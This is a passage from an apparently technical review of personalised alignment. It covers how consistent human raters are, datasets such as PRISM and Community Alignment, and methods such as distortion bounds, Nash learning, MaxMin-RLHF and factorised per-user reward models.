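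A personalised model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate. Someone who picks the same response 80% of the time will repeat their choice only 68% of the time, yet a predictor that always names their favourite is right 80% of the time. The bound for shared accuracy also applies to personalised accuracy, with $R$ in place of $A$. If $A$ is 68% and $R$ is 82%, the best shared predictor is right 68% to 80% of the time and the best personalised one 82% to 90%. Personalisation can then improve accuracy by between 2 and 22 points, so the quick check can settle only clear cases.

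### How consistent people are

Few studies have asked people to judge the same chatbot responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare answers to their own past queries, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 77%. Switching to a tie counted as not repeating the choice, so people might look more consistent if ties weren't allowed. If the 68% is taken at face value, even a perfect personalised predictor could reach only 80% accuracy on such pairs.

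People can also be inconsistent within a single sitting. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked 530 people to talk to four models, rate each conversation on a scale and rank the models. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. Across all pairs of models, the ratings and rankings gave the same order about 78% of the time. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because rating a conversation and ranking the models are different questions.

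The same people's general preferences seemed much steadier. Two years earlier, each had written a short description of how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. Agreeing with one's own words is an easy test, and 47% edited the text when given the chance, though usually only slightly. The two results are still compatible, because Karl may want detailed answers for years and yet be unsure which of two detailed answers is better.

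In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for repeated judgments in PRISM, a large public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

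The researchers then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which both the prompt and the response were repeated exactly. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, or answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. Only one seemed to be a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases. Across PRISM as a whole, about 80% of the near-duplicates stayed within the 15-point limit.

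People may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 trials. This suggests that many of the choices weren't firmly held, but it doesn't measure consistency, because someone who forgets a choice may still make it again.

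Removing inconsistent annotators can change a dataset's results. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Developers who filter annotators should therefore report results from before and after filtering.

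High consistency doesn't prove that users differ in taste, either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could repeat their answers perfectly, so $R$ would exceed $A$, even though clearer instructions might remove the difference. Repeated judgments show that a difference is stable, but a developer has to ask people for their reasons to find out why they differ.

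If nobody has judged the same item twice, developers can use weaker checks. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* removes each rater's average and each item's average from the ratings, then tests whether what remains is consistent between halves of the data. It also tests whether a collaborative filter, which predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes, does better than the population average. If the data consist of comparisons, a developer could fit a simple model to half of each user's choices and see whether it predicts the other half better than a pooled model does. An improvement is evidence of stable differences, but a failure may only mean that the model was too weak or that there was too little data. Wu and Bodhwani note that records collected over time can also help separate lasting preferences from those that drift or depend on context.

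### How well the majority predicts each user

Agreement and consistency rates are averages, so they can hide a few users whom a shared model serves very badly. Majority-vote accuracy, how often the majority's choice matches a given user's, can reveal them. Dong and colleagues classify anyone below 50% as a minority user. A rate near 50% could come from unusual tastes, indifference or carelessness. Random errors pull the rate towards 50%, so they can't explain a rate far below that over many pairs. If the majority's choice matches a user's only a third of the time, predicting the opposite of the majority's choice would be right two-thirds of the time.

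The developer should leave a user's own vote out when working out the majority. If five people vote by tossing coins, each person matches the majority 69% of the time because their own vote helps decide it. With three people, the figure is 75%.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that the majority label of three human annotators matched an individual annotator's label 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness, excluding items where all three differed. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because three people choosing at random among three labels would score 71% on the same measure.

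### What happened when Dong and colleagues applied the measures

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, only one of which records human choices. It consists of Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and they used the judgments of the five annotators who contributed most. The other two datasets are synthetic. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models simulate users, and blending their scores simulates more. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, amount of information and style.

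Two of the eight methods were not personalised: an off-the-shelf reward model and a shared one trained on the pooled comparisons. The researchers also trained a separate model for each user, added the user's identifier to the prompt, and gave a language model three of the user's past choices as examples. The remaining three were published methods designed for personal preferences. One of them, Personalized RM, learns a user vector (a short list of numbers that stands for a user's preferences) together with a model that everyone shares. It was the most accurate method on all three datasets at the largest training size:

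| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Majority-vote accuracy, by user | Shared reward model | Personalized RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 49% | 81–87% | 64% | 68% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 33–93% | 74% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 51–59% | 49% | 86% |

The gains were 4, 14 and 37 percentage points, rising with the room for personalisation as the researchers had predicted. However, there were only three datasets, and simulated users never contradict themselves, which makes the room in the two synthetic datasets as large as it could be. Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgments from the Reddit annotators, but they expected human consistency to be no higher than about 90%, which would leave at most a few points of room in the Reddit data.

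On the Reddit summaries, the majority's choice matched each annotator's at least 81% of the time, while the best personalised model reached 68%. Even if including each annotator's own vote in the majority inflated the 81% figure somewhat, a shared model that predicted the majority well would probably have improved accuracy more than personalisation did. Separate models for each annotator scored 62%, slightly below the shared model. Each separate model could learn from only one annotator's comparisons, and the five annotators mostly agreed.

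Accuracy varied more between users than the averages suggest. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the shared model was right about that user 35% of the time. Personalized RM raised this to 57%, and a separate model reached 71%. Separate models were between 83% and 95% accurate for the other seven users, so even the method with the best average was least accurate for the user in the minority.

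The researchers also tested new users with little history, again on PersonalLLM. Group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a model to infer preferences from a few examples, reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100 or 300. A separate model trained on a user's full data also reached 85%, while the shared model reached 74%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave only 73% to 75%. A real person might be willing to make 30 comparisons, but would not answer with the perfect consistency of a simulated user.

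Finally, Dong and colleagues checked whether fitting individual preferences damaged the reward models' other abilities. They report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests, which they call the personalisation tax. Their detailed results don't show that personalisation caused these declines. The original reward model picked the better answer on 92% of safety questions and 84% of reasoning questions. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate user models scored 82% and 77%, but the shared model scored only 70% and 58%. The shared model also lost more on PersonalLLM, and the separate models lost nothing on the Reddit data. Further training on conflicting or artificial labels therefore seems a likelier cause than personalisation. The tests measured how reward models score answers, not what a language model trained on those scores would write.

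### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains the kind of human data that such tests need. Its 1,500 participants were English speakers born in 75 countries, and they included samples designed to match the populations of the UK and the US. Participants described their values and the behaviour they wanted from an AI model, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, they wrote their own prompt and rated the answers of up to four models on a sliding scale. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the participant's values or a controversial subject. The dataset links each of the 68,371 ratings to the participant's pseudonymous identifier and profile.

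No model suited most people. In the US sample, the most popular model was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others. Some of that spread must be noise, because people's own ratings and rankings often disagree. Some also arises because people asked about different things, and some models handled controversial topics better than everyday requests. To reduce the effect of subject matter, the researchers looked for groups of people who had asked essentially the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who had all asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such groups, although the participants hadn't all rated the same answers.

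PRISM is less suited to the measurements described above. Participants wrote their own prompts, so several users rarely judged the same pair of responses, which makes the agreement rate hard to compute. *Drift* (2025) notes that each person contributed at most 50 instances, too few to build a reliable reward model for every user. This may partly explain why personalised training has so far added little to pooled training on this dataset. PRISM's researchers also told the models to keep their answers under 50 words, so that length wouldn't dominate the ratings. This was sensible for comparing models, but Ruth and Karl would have had almost no way to show what they disagree about.

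### When the responses are too alike

The 50-word limit is one case of a wider problem, which is that people can only choose between the responses they see. If both explanations of a heat pump are long, Ruth's choice won't reveal that she wanted a short one. Her preference is then missing from the dataset even before anyone pools it, and no method of analysis can recover it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, measures how often this happens with values. The survey firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses to represent opposite values and a balance between them, using two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the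 other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival" values) to one on self-expression.

People in every country spread widely across both scales. All 21 language models tested in English clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, in a region that contained only 41% of the human participants. Drawing several answers at random from a model added little variety. A set of four contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time.

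As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. It raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

To test whether the change affected learning, they had a GPT-4o-based judge choose which response to each PRISM prompt better fitted a given value, then trained models on its choices. With ordinary responses, even PRISM's original ones from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the untrained model only about half the time. With responses from negatively correlated sampling, the fine-tuned models did better about 70% to 90% of the time. The prompts and the judge stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate responses. But the same judge labelled the training data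 and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have noticed the improvement.

The researchers used this sampling method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts. That overlap allows a developer to calculate majority-vote accuracy and agreement between users directly, though estimating consistency still requires repeated judgments or one of the weaker checks. The dataset seems to contain personal signal. Movva's *What's in My Human Feedback?* describes responses using features that people can interpret, and reports that giving each annotator their own weights on the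 subjective features improved predictions of their choices.

The estimate of room for personalisation also depends on how varied the responses are, because people disagree more often over two responses that differ sharply in values than over two ordinary answers from the same assistant. Ordinary pairs can miss preferences that a more flexible assistant could serve, while deliberately varied pairs can exaggerate how often those preferences matter. Measuring agreement and consistency on both kinds of pair would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of responses.

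## Improving the shared objective instead

A developer who finds little room for personalisation, or who never recorded who made each comparison, can still try to build a better shared model. The proposed remedies need different data and favour different users.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each response a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and judge a model by the average utility of its responses across all users. The distortion of a training method, given unlimited data, is

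$$\max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best average utility that any shared model could achieve}}{\text{average utility that the trained model achieves}}$$

A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best shared model. If the distortion is 2, users in some population get only half the average utility that the best shared model would have given them.

In this model, a user picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y_1) - u(y_2)))$, where $u$ is that user's utility. This $\beta$ measures how reliably users pick what they prefer, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ that weights the KL penalty. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time.

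If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. At $\beta = 5$ this is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.53, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the average utility they could have had.

The proof uses the flattening of the logistic curve, which also caused the error in the 80–20 population. Suppose that just under a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other response. The rest get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other response. At $\beta = 5$, the minority's near-certain choices and the majority's hesitant ones cancel out, so A wins half its comparisons against every other response. The other responses also tie with each other. No method can pick out A from these data except by luck, even though A's average utility is about 0.20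 and the others' is 0.08. The ratio is 2.48, and it approaches 2.53 as the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority shrinks to keep the comparisons tied.

When each user makes two or more comparisons, a method could look for patterns within one person's choices. But the bound still holds for any method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others, and this includes standard training.

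Gölz and colleagues consider the bound tolerable. If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One method reaches the bound exactly using the same anonymous comparisons as standard training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the proportion of people who prefer the first. They then look for the language model $\pi$ that does best against its strongest rival $\pi'$:

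$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a model. In practice, one algorithm generates one response from the current model and another from a blend of the current and starting models, then uses the predicted preference between them as the reward.

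Both players have the same options, so the equilibrium model wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted rival. Gölz and colleagues apply this to the rival with the highest average utility. Write $U_N$ for the Nash model's average utility and $U_B$ for the best rival's. They prove that

$$P(\pi_N \succ \pi_B) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\Big(\tfrac14 U_N - \ell_\beta U_B\Big), \qquad \ell_\beta = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

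The left side can't be negative, so $U_B/U_N$ is at most $1/(4\ell_\beta)$, which is the same expression as the lower bound. The argument still works when a KL limit keeps both models near the starting model.

Standard reward-based training has no such guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion at $\beta = 5$ is above 2.53 but no more than the square of that figure, about 6.4. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues' construction has three responses, and at $\beta = 5$ these numbers fit it:

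| Response | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B beats C more often, so the reward model scores it above A. This does no harm if the language model can learn to write C, which scores highest. But if the starting model almost never writes C, the KL limit leaves a choice between A and B, and training picks B. A would have given users more than six times the average utility. In a similar example with $\beta = 10$ and a minority of 0.02%, the ratio is about 500, while the Nash guarantee is 5. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares A directly with B, and most people prefer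 A.

The example relies on a dataset full of responses that the starting model rarely writes. A developer could end up with such a dataset by reusing comparisons of another model's output. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the exponential result holds when the comparisons come from the starting model itself.

Nash learning favours whichever response wins head-to-head votes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red has seven pairwise wins and blue has six, so the Borda count, which standard training follows, picks red. Nash learning picks blue, which beats each of the others by three votes to two. In the 80–20 population, however, Nash learning makes the same mistake as standard training. It picks the response with the lower average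 benefit because that response wins 58.5% of the comparisons.

Nash learning also doesn't help Karl if 60% of people prefer Ruth's short answer. With only two answers and no KL limit, the equilibrium always gives the short one. As *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, the solution has to mix responses when none is preferred by a majority. Munos and colleagues describe three nearly equal groups whose preferences form a cycle. Standard training picks one response for everyone, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can change which one it picks. Nash learning gives each response about a third of the time. The researchers think this better reflects the population's diversity, though each user still gets an answer at random.

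### Raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, are more concerned with minorities than with the average. They start from what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. If $\phi^*$ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward and $\phi_u^*$ for those of group $u$'s own reward, then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

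where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the response features. With two groups of 80% and 20%, the bound is four times as large for the smaller group. A second theorem carries the mismatch over to the trained language model. The result establishes that one reward can't match every group, but not that a tolerable compromise is impossible.

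The method first groups annotators by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, refitting each model on its own annotators, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the model to raise that reward, subject to a KL penalty. The developer needs annotator identifiers and must choose the number of groups in advance.

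The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of users. As one group came to outnumber the other by ten to one, a pooled reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. They then had GPT-4 compare the trained language models' answers with those of the original model. These were the win rates for the group that was outnumbered in the 10:1 data:

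| Pair of groups | Pooled, 10:1 data | Pooled, balanced data | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Balancing the data alone produced much of the improvement. MaxMin's training data was also balanced, so the fairest estimate is that the method itself added 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, so gains of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The other group lost almost nothing, but the comparison was with the original model. Both groups can prefer a better-trained model to the original without either getting its ideal answer.

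Comparing rewards between groups is also a problem. Suppose Ruth's reward is 2 for the short answer and 0 for the detailed one, while Karl's is 0 and 1. Without a KL penalty, a max-min model gives the short answer a third of the time, so each has an expected reward of 0.67. Now suppose 10 is added to both of Karl's rewards. This doesn't change the predictions of his choices, but Ruth's reward is now always the lower one, so the model always writes the short answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of rewards avoid this dependence on arbitrary constants, which rules out max-min unless the developer adds an assumption.

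In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure each person's welfare relative to a random choice between the two responses. They then maximise average welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen floor. The solution gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Max-min corresponds to the highest floor that everyone can reach.

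The researchers fitted preferences for 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Both standard training and maximising average welfare left some people worse off than a random choice would. Floors on individual welfare prevented this, but higher floors reduced average welfare more, and a small number of people accounted for the loss. Since the median annotator made 67 comparisons and the researchers fitted 15 weights per person, some of those people's preferences may have been badly estimated rather than unusual.

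### Fitting individual rewards, then combining them

If developers know which comparisons came from the same person and have enough from each person, they can estimate individual rewards and decide afterwards how to combine them. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write person $i$'s reward as $\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta_i$. They fit the features $\psi$ using everyone's comparisons and give each person their own weights $\theta_i$. They then combine the rewards using a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, and train one model on the result.

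The choice of rule determines who benefits. An average favours people with large reward gaps, and a minimum favours whoever is worst off. Aouad and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in support of adding utilities. Under this theorem, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms of choice under risk, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is. The theorem doesn't show how to put Ruth's and Karl's utilities on the same scale.

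Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the individual rewards, using the average to relabel the comparisons, and training on the new labels. They also found a way to learn the average without separate reward models. Every type of user judges the same pair of responses, and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours one response over the other are the product of the individual users' odds, so the log odds are the sum of their reward gaps.

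In the 80–20 population, take four people who prefer B by 1 and one who prefers A by 6. A is better on average, and a unanimous verdict for A is $e^{6-4}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as one for B. However, all five agree on only 0.6% of attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind must discard the disagreements to find the right answer. In their simulation with three types of user, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs.

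People may also exaggerate their preferences if they know that strong ones count for more. Park and colleagues address this for a different kind of feedback, in which people assign a probability to each answer. Their method attaches costs to these reports so that honesty is the best strategy. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider letting people vote only on which response is better. Nobody can then gain by exaggerating, but the votes no longer reveal when a minority has a strong preference.

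### Using response times

Response times might reveal strength of preference without any identifiers. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches either $b$, and they choose one option, or $-b$, and they choose the other. The evidence drifts at a rate $v$ equal to the difference in utility between the options, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. If the developer ignores the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, with a choice probability of $\sigma(2bv)$.

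In the 80–20 population, the minority would take a little over a third as long to choose, on average, as the majority, so response times contain information that the choices lack.

The researchers code each choice as $z_i = +1$ or $-1$ and estimate the average utility difference by

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

where $w_b$ gives quick choices more weight. They derive $w_b$ so that each term's expected value is exactly that person's $v$. The expected value of the choice alone is $\tanh(bv)$, which flattens as preferences get stronger. One anonymous choice per person is therefore enough, and the developer can estimate $b$ from the same response times. If the model holds, distortion falls to 1 as the data grow, so the method favours the response with the highest average utility.

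The evidence from real people concerns money rather than chatbot responses. In the data, 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Estimates from anonymous samples closely matched the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences. With choices alone, the cosine similarity was about 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, so pooling had caused little error even before adding response times raised the similarity to 0.998.

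Chatbot responses are a harder case, because people spend much of the time reading. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a hasty annotator could look like one with strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets don't record response times.

### Arrow's theorem

Researchers often cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as a reason to doubt pooled objectives. The theorem concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Such a rule should work for any set of individual rankings and always give a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too, and its order of any two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences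 always prevail, meets all these conditions. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that a voting rule with these properties would give one person all the authority.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three people rank three tones from best to worst. The first ranks them formal, friendly, playful; the second friendly, playful, formal; and the third playful, formal, friendly. Two of the three prefer formal to friendly, two prefer friendly to playful, and two prefer playful to formal, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

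Existing methods avoid dictatorship by giving up one of the conditions. Standard training scores each response, so it always gives a consistent ranking, but its order of two responses can depend on how often a third was sampled, as in the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues. Nash learning doesn't produce a ranking.

Arrow's theorem also takes only rankings as input. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that later work in the field also combines grades, approvals and measures of preference strength. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) adds that the theorem depends on treating different people's preferences as incomparable, which may not be necessary for AI systems. Averaging fitted rewards or using response times avoids the theorem only if the developer can justify comparing one person's numbers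 with another's.

Arrow's theorem is a poor explanation of what Ruth and Karl lose. It doesn't apply when there are only two answers, because a majority vote then meets all of Arrow's conditions, yet Karl still gets the answer he didn't want. The theorem also doesn't measure how much users lose from a flawed rule, whereas distortion does.

### Opposite answers to the same prompt

A shared policy's probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ depend only on the prompt, so Ruth and Karl get the same probabilities when they type the same question. If the model gives the short answer with probability $p$, Ruth gets what she wants with probability $p$ and Karl with probability $1-p$, which averages 50% for any $p$. Karl can ask for more detail, which changes the prompt, but no training objective can make the policy treat the two users differently while their prompts are identical.

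*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an equivalent example in which every shared policy has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy given each user's type achieves 1. Distortion compares a shared policy only with other shared policies, so every shared policy in this example has perfect distortion.

Information about users helps only if it is related to what they want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it is unrelated, the worst-case bound stays the same. They also tested their own method, which adapts to groups, on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, grouping people by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They simulated one comparison per person and measured each group's results against the best single mix of coffees for that group. For the worst-served group, the average ratio was 1.28 with Nash learning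 and 1.08 with the group-based method. Serving the coffees at random, at 1.12, also did better than Nash learning, because Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. People of the same age and expertise can still want different coffees, and the ratios don't measure what they lose by sharing one mix.

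## Learning a reward model for each user

To give Ruth and Karl different answers to the same question, a developer has to learn what each of them wants. Most methods train one large model on everybody's comparisons and add a small personal part for each user, because few users would supply enough comparisons to train a separate reward model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, say a reward model usually needs thousands of comparisons. In their tests, separate models needed about 25 times as much data from each user as a model that shared most of its parameters across users.

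### The factorised reward

The commonest design describes each response by a few shared features and gives each user their own weights on them:

$$r(x,y,u) = \lambda_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_u^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

A shared network computes $J$ features $\phi(x,y)$ from the prompt $x$ and response $y$. The user vector $\lambda_u$ holds one weight per feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, user $u$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda_u \cdot d)$, where $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. All users' comparisons help train the features, so a new user needs to supply only enough data to set $J$ weights.

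Suppose there are two features, brevity and formality, and Ruth's vector starts at (0, 0). After each comparison, a simple learning rule moves the vector towards the features of the response she chose:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \big[1 - \sigma(\lambda \cdot d)\big]\, d$$

Here $d$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The bracket is the probability that the model had given to the wrong choice, so surprising choices move the vector furthest. Three comparisons give:

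| Ruth's choice | $d$ | Predicted chance of that choice | Updated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and casual over long and formal | (1, −1) | 50% | (0.50, −0.50) |
| Short over long, equally formal | (1, 0) | 62% | (0.88, −0.50) |
| Short and formal over long and casual | (1, 1) | 59% | (1.28, −0.09) |

The first comparison did not show whether Ruth preferred short answers or casual ones. After the last, the model predicts a 78% chance that she prefers the shorter of two equally formal answers, and close to an even chance when only formality differs. If Karl had made the opposite choice each time, his weight vector over the same features would be (−1.28, 0.09). But if every pair had set a short casual answer against a long formal one, the two weights would always have moved by equal and opposite amounts, and no number of comparisons would have shown whether Ruth cared about length or formality.

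Ruth's choices were also consistent, so a larger brevity weight would always fit them better. Developers stop the weight from growing without limit by penalising large weights or restricting their range.

### Learning the shared features

The developer has no ready-made features, such as one labelled "brevity", and must learn them from users' choices. In PReF, a method introduced by Shenfeld and colleagues, the training data form a grid with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and a 1 or 0 for each choice. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large grid as the product of two thin ones, gives a first estimate of the user vectors and the feature differences. Training then adjusts both to fit the choices better. The researchers found that results varied much more between runs when training started from random values instead.

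The learned features needn't mean anything individually, because multiplying them by any invertible matrix, and the user vectors by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every reward unchanged. Still, when the researchers simulated users with known traits and asked GPT-4 to describe the main directions in the learned features, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to traits they had built in. On PRISM, using more than six features brought little further improvement when each user supplied 40 comparisons.

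PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs. PRISM has almost no such overlap, so the researchers filled the gap with choices simulated by language models, 50 per prompt. They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to set their vector and 15 more between a default GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to that vector. The adapted version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). It was compared with the default answer, not with one adapted to somebody else, so part of the gain could have come from changes that most people would like.

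*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but freezes an existing reward model and learns only a linear map from its 4,096 internal numbers to a handful of scores. Each user's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so a personal reward is a weighted average of a few shared reward functions. The method doesn't need overlapping judgments. On PRISM, with about four comparisons from each new user, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of their other choices, compared with 61.0% for a shared Bradley-Terry model built on the same frozen network. On the Reddit summaries, 50 comparisons from each new annotator raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 66.7%, which fits the earlier evidence that those annotators mostly agreed.

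### Embeddings, prototypes and encoders

P-RLHF puts the personal part inside the language model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user a learned embedding, $e_u = e_0 + o_u$, made of a component common to everyone and a personal offset. The model receives it in front of the prompt, as if it were a few extra tokens. Training uses a form of DPO with two terms:

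$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(e_u) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(e_0)$$

Both terms use the same comparisons, but the second doesn't include who made them. This second term trains $e_0$ to represent what users have in common, which gives the model a sensible default for new users. As in ordinary DPO, there is no separate reward model. In another version, each user's embedding is a mixture of a few shared ones, which takes fewer parameters.

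On PRISM, GPT-4o role-played each user and compared P-RLHF's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. Both models had the users' written profiles. P-RLHF won 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, depending on the version. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so a rate somewhat above 50% doesn't always mean that P-RLHF won more often than it lost. A version without the written profiles had a 65% win rate on a larger sample of 256 turns from 70 users.

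In a simulation in the same paper, three of ten annotators always chose the shorter of two summaries. The trained model gave those three empty summaries, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as the correct solution because those simulated users would always prefer something shorter, but Ruth would not always prefer a shorter summary.

PAL avoids this by giving each user an ideal point, a location in feature space, and scoring responses by how close they come to it. The idea is from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. If length were the only feature and Ruth's ideal were three sentences, she would prefer one sentence to six, but three to either. With $f$ for the learned features and $a_u$ for the user's ideal point, the reward is $-\|f(x,y) - f(a_u)\|^2$, and expanding the squares gives the gap between two responses:

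$$2f(a_u)\cdot\big[f(x,y_1)-f(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\|f(x,y_1)\|^2 - \|f(x,y_2)\|^2\big]$$

The left-hand term is the factorised reward again. The rest is the same for every user and penalises extreme responses. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) build each ideal point as a weighted mixture of $K$ prototype users, so a new user's comparisons only need to determine $K$ weights. A user who has made no comparisons yet can be given the average mixture. They report that a small two-layer network on top of a frozen model predicted choices between summaries about as accurately as much larger shared reward models. They also argue that rigid instructions to annotators remove the differences between people from existing datasets.

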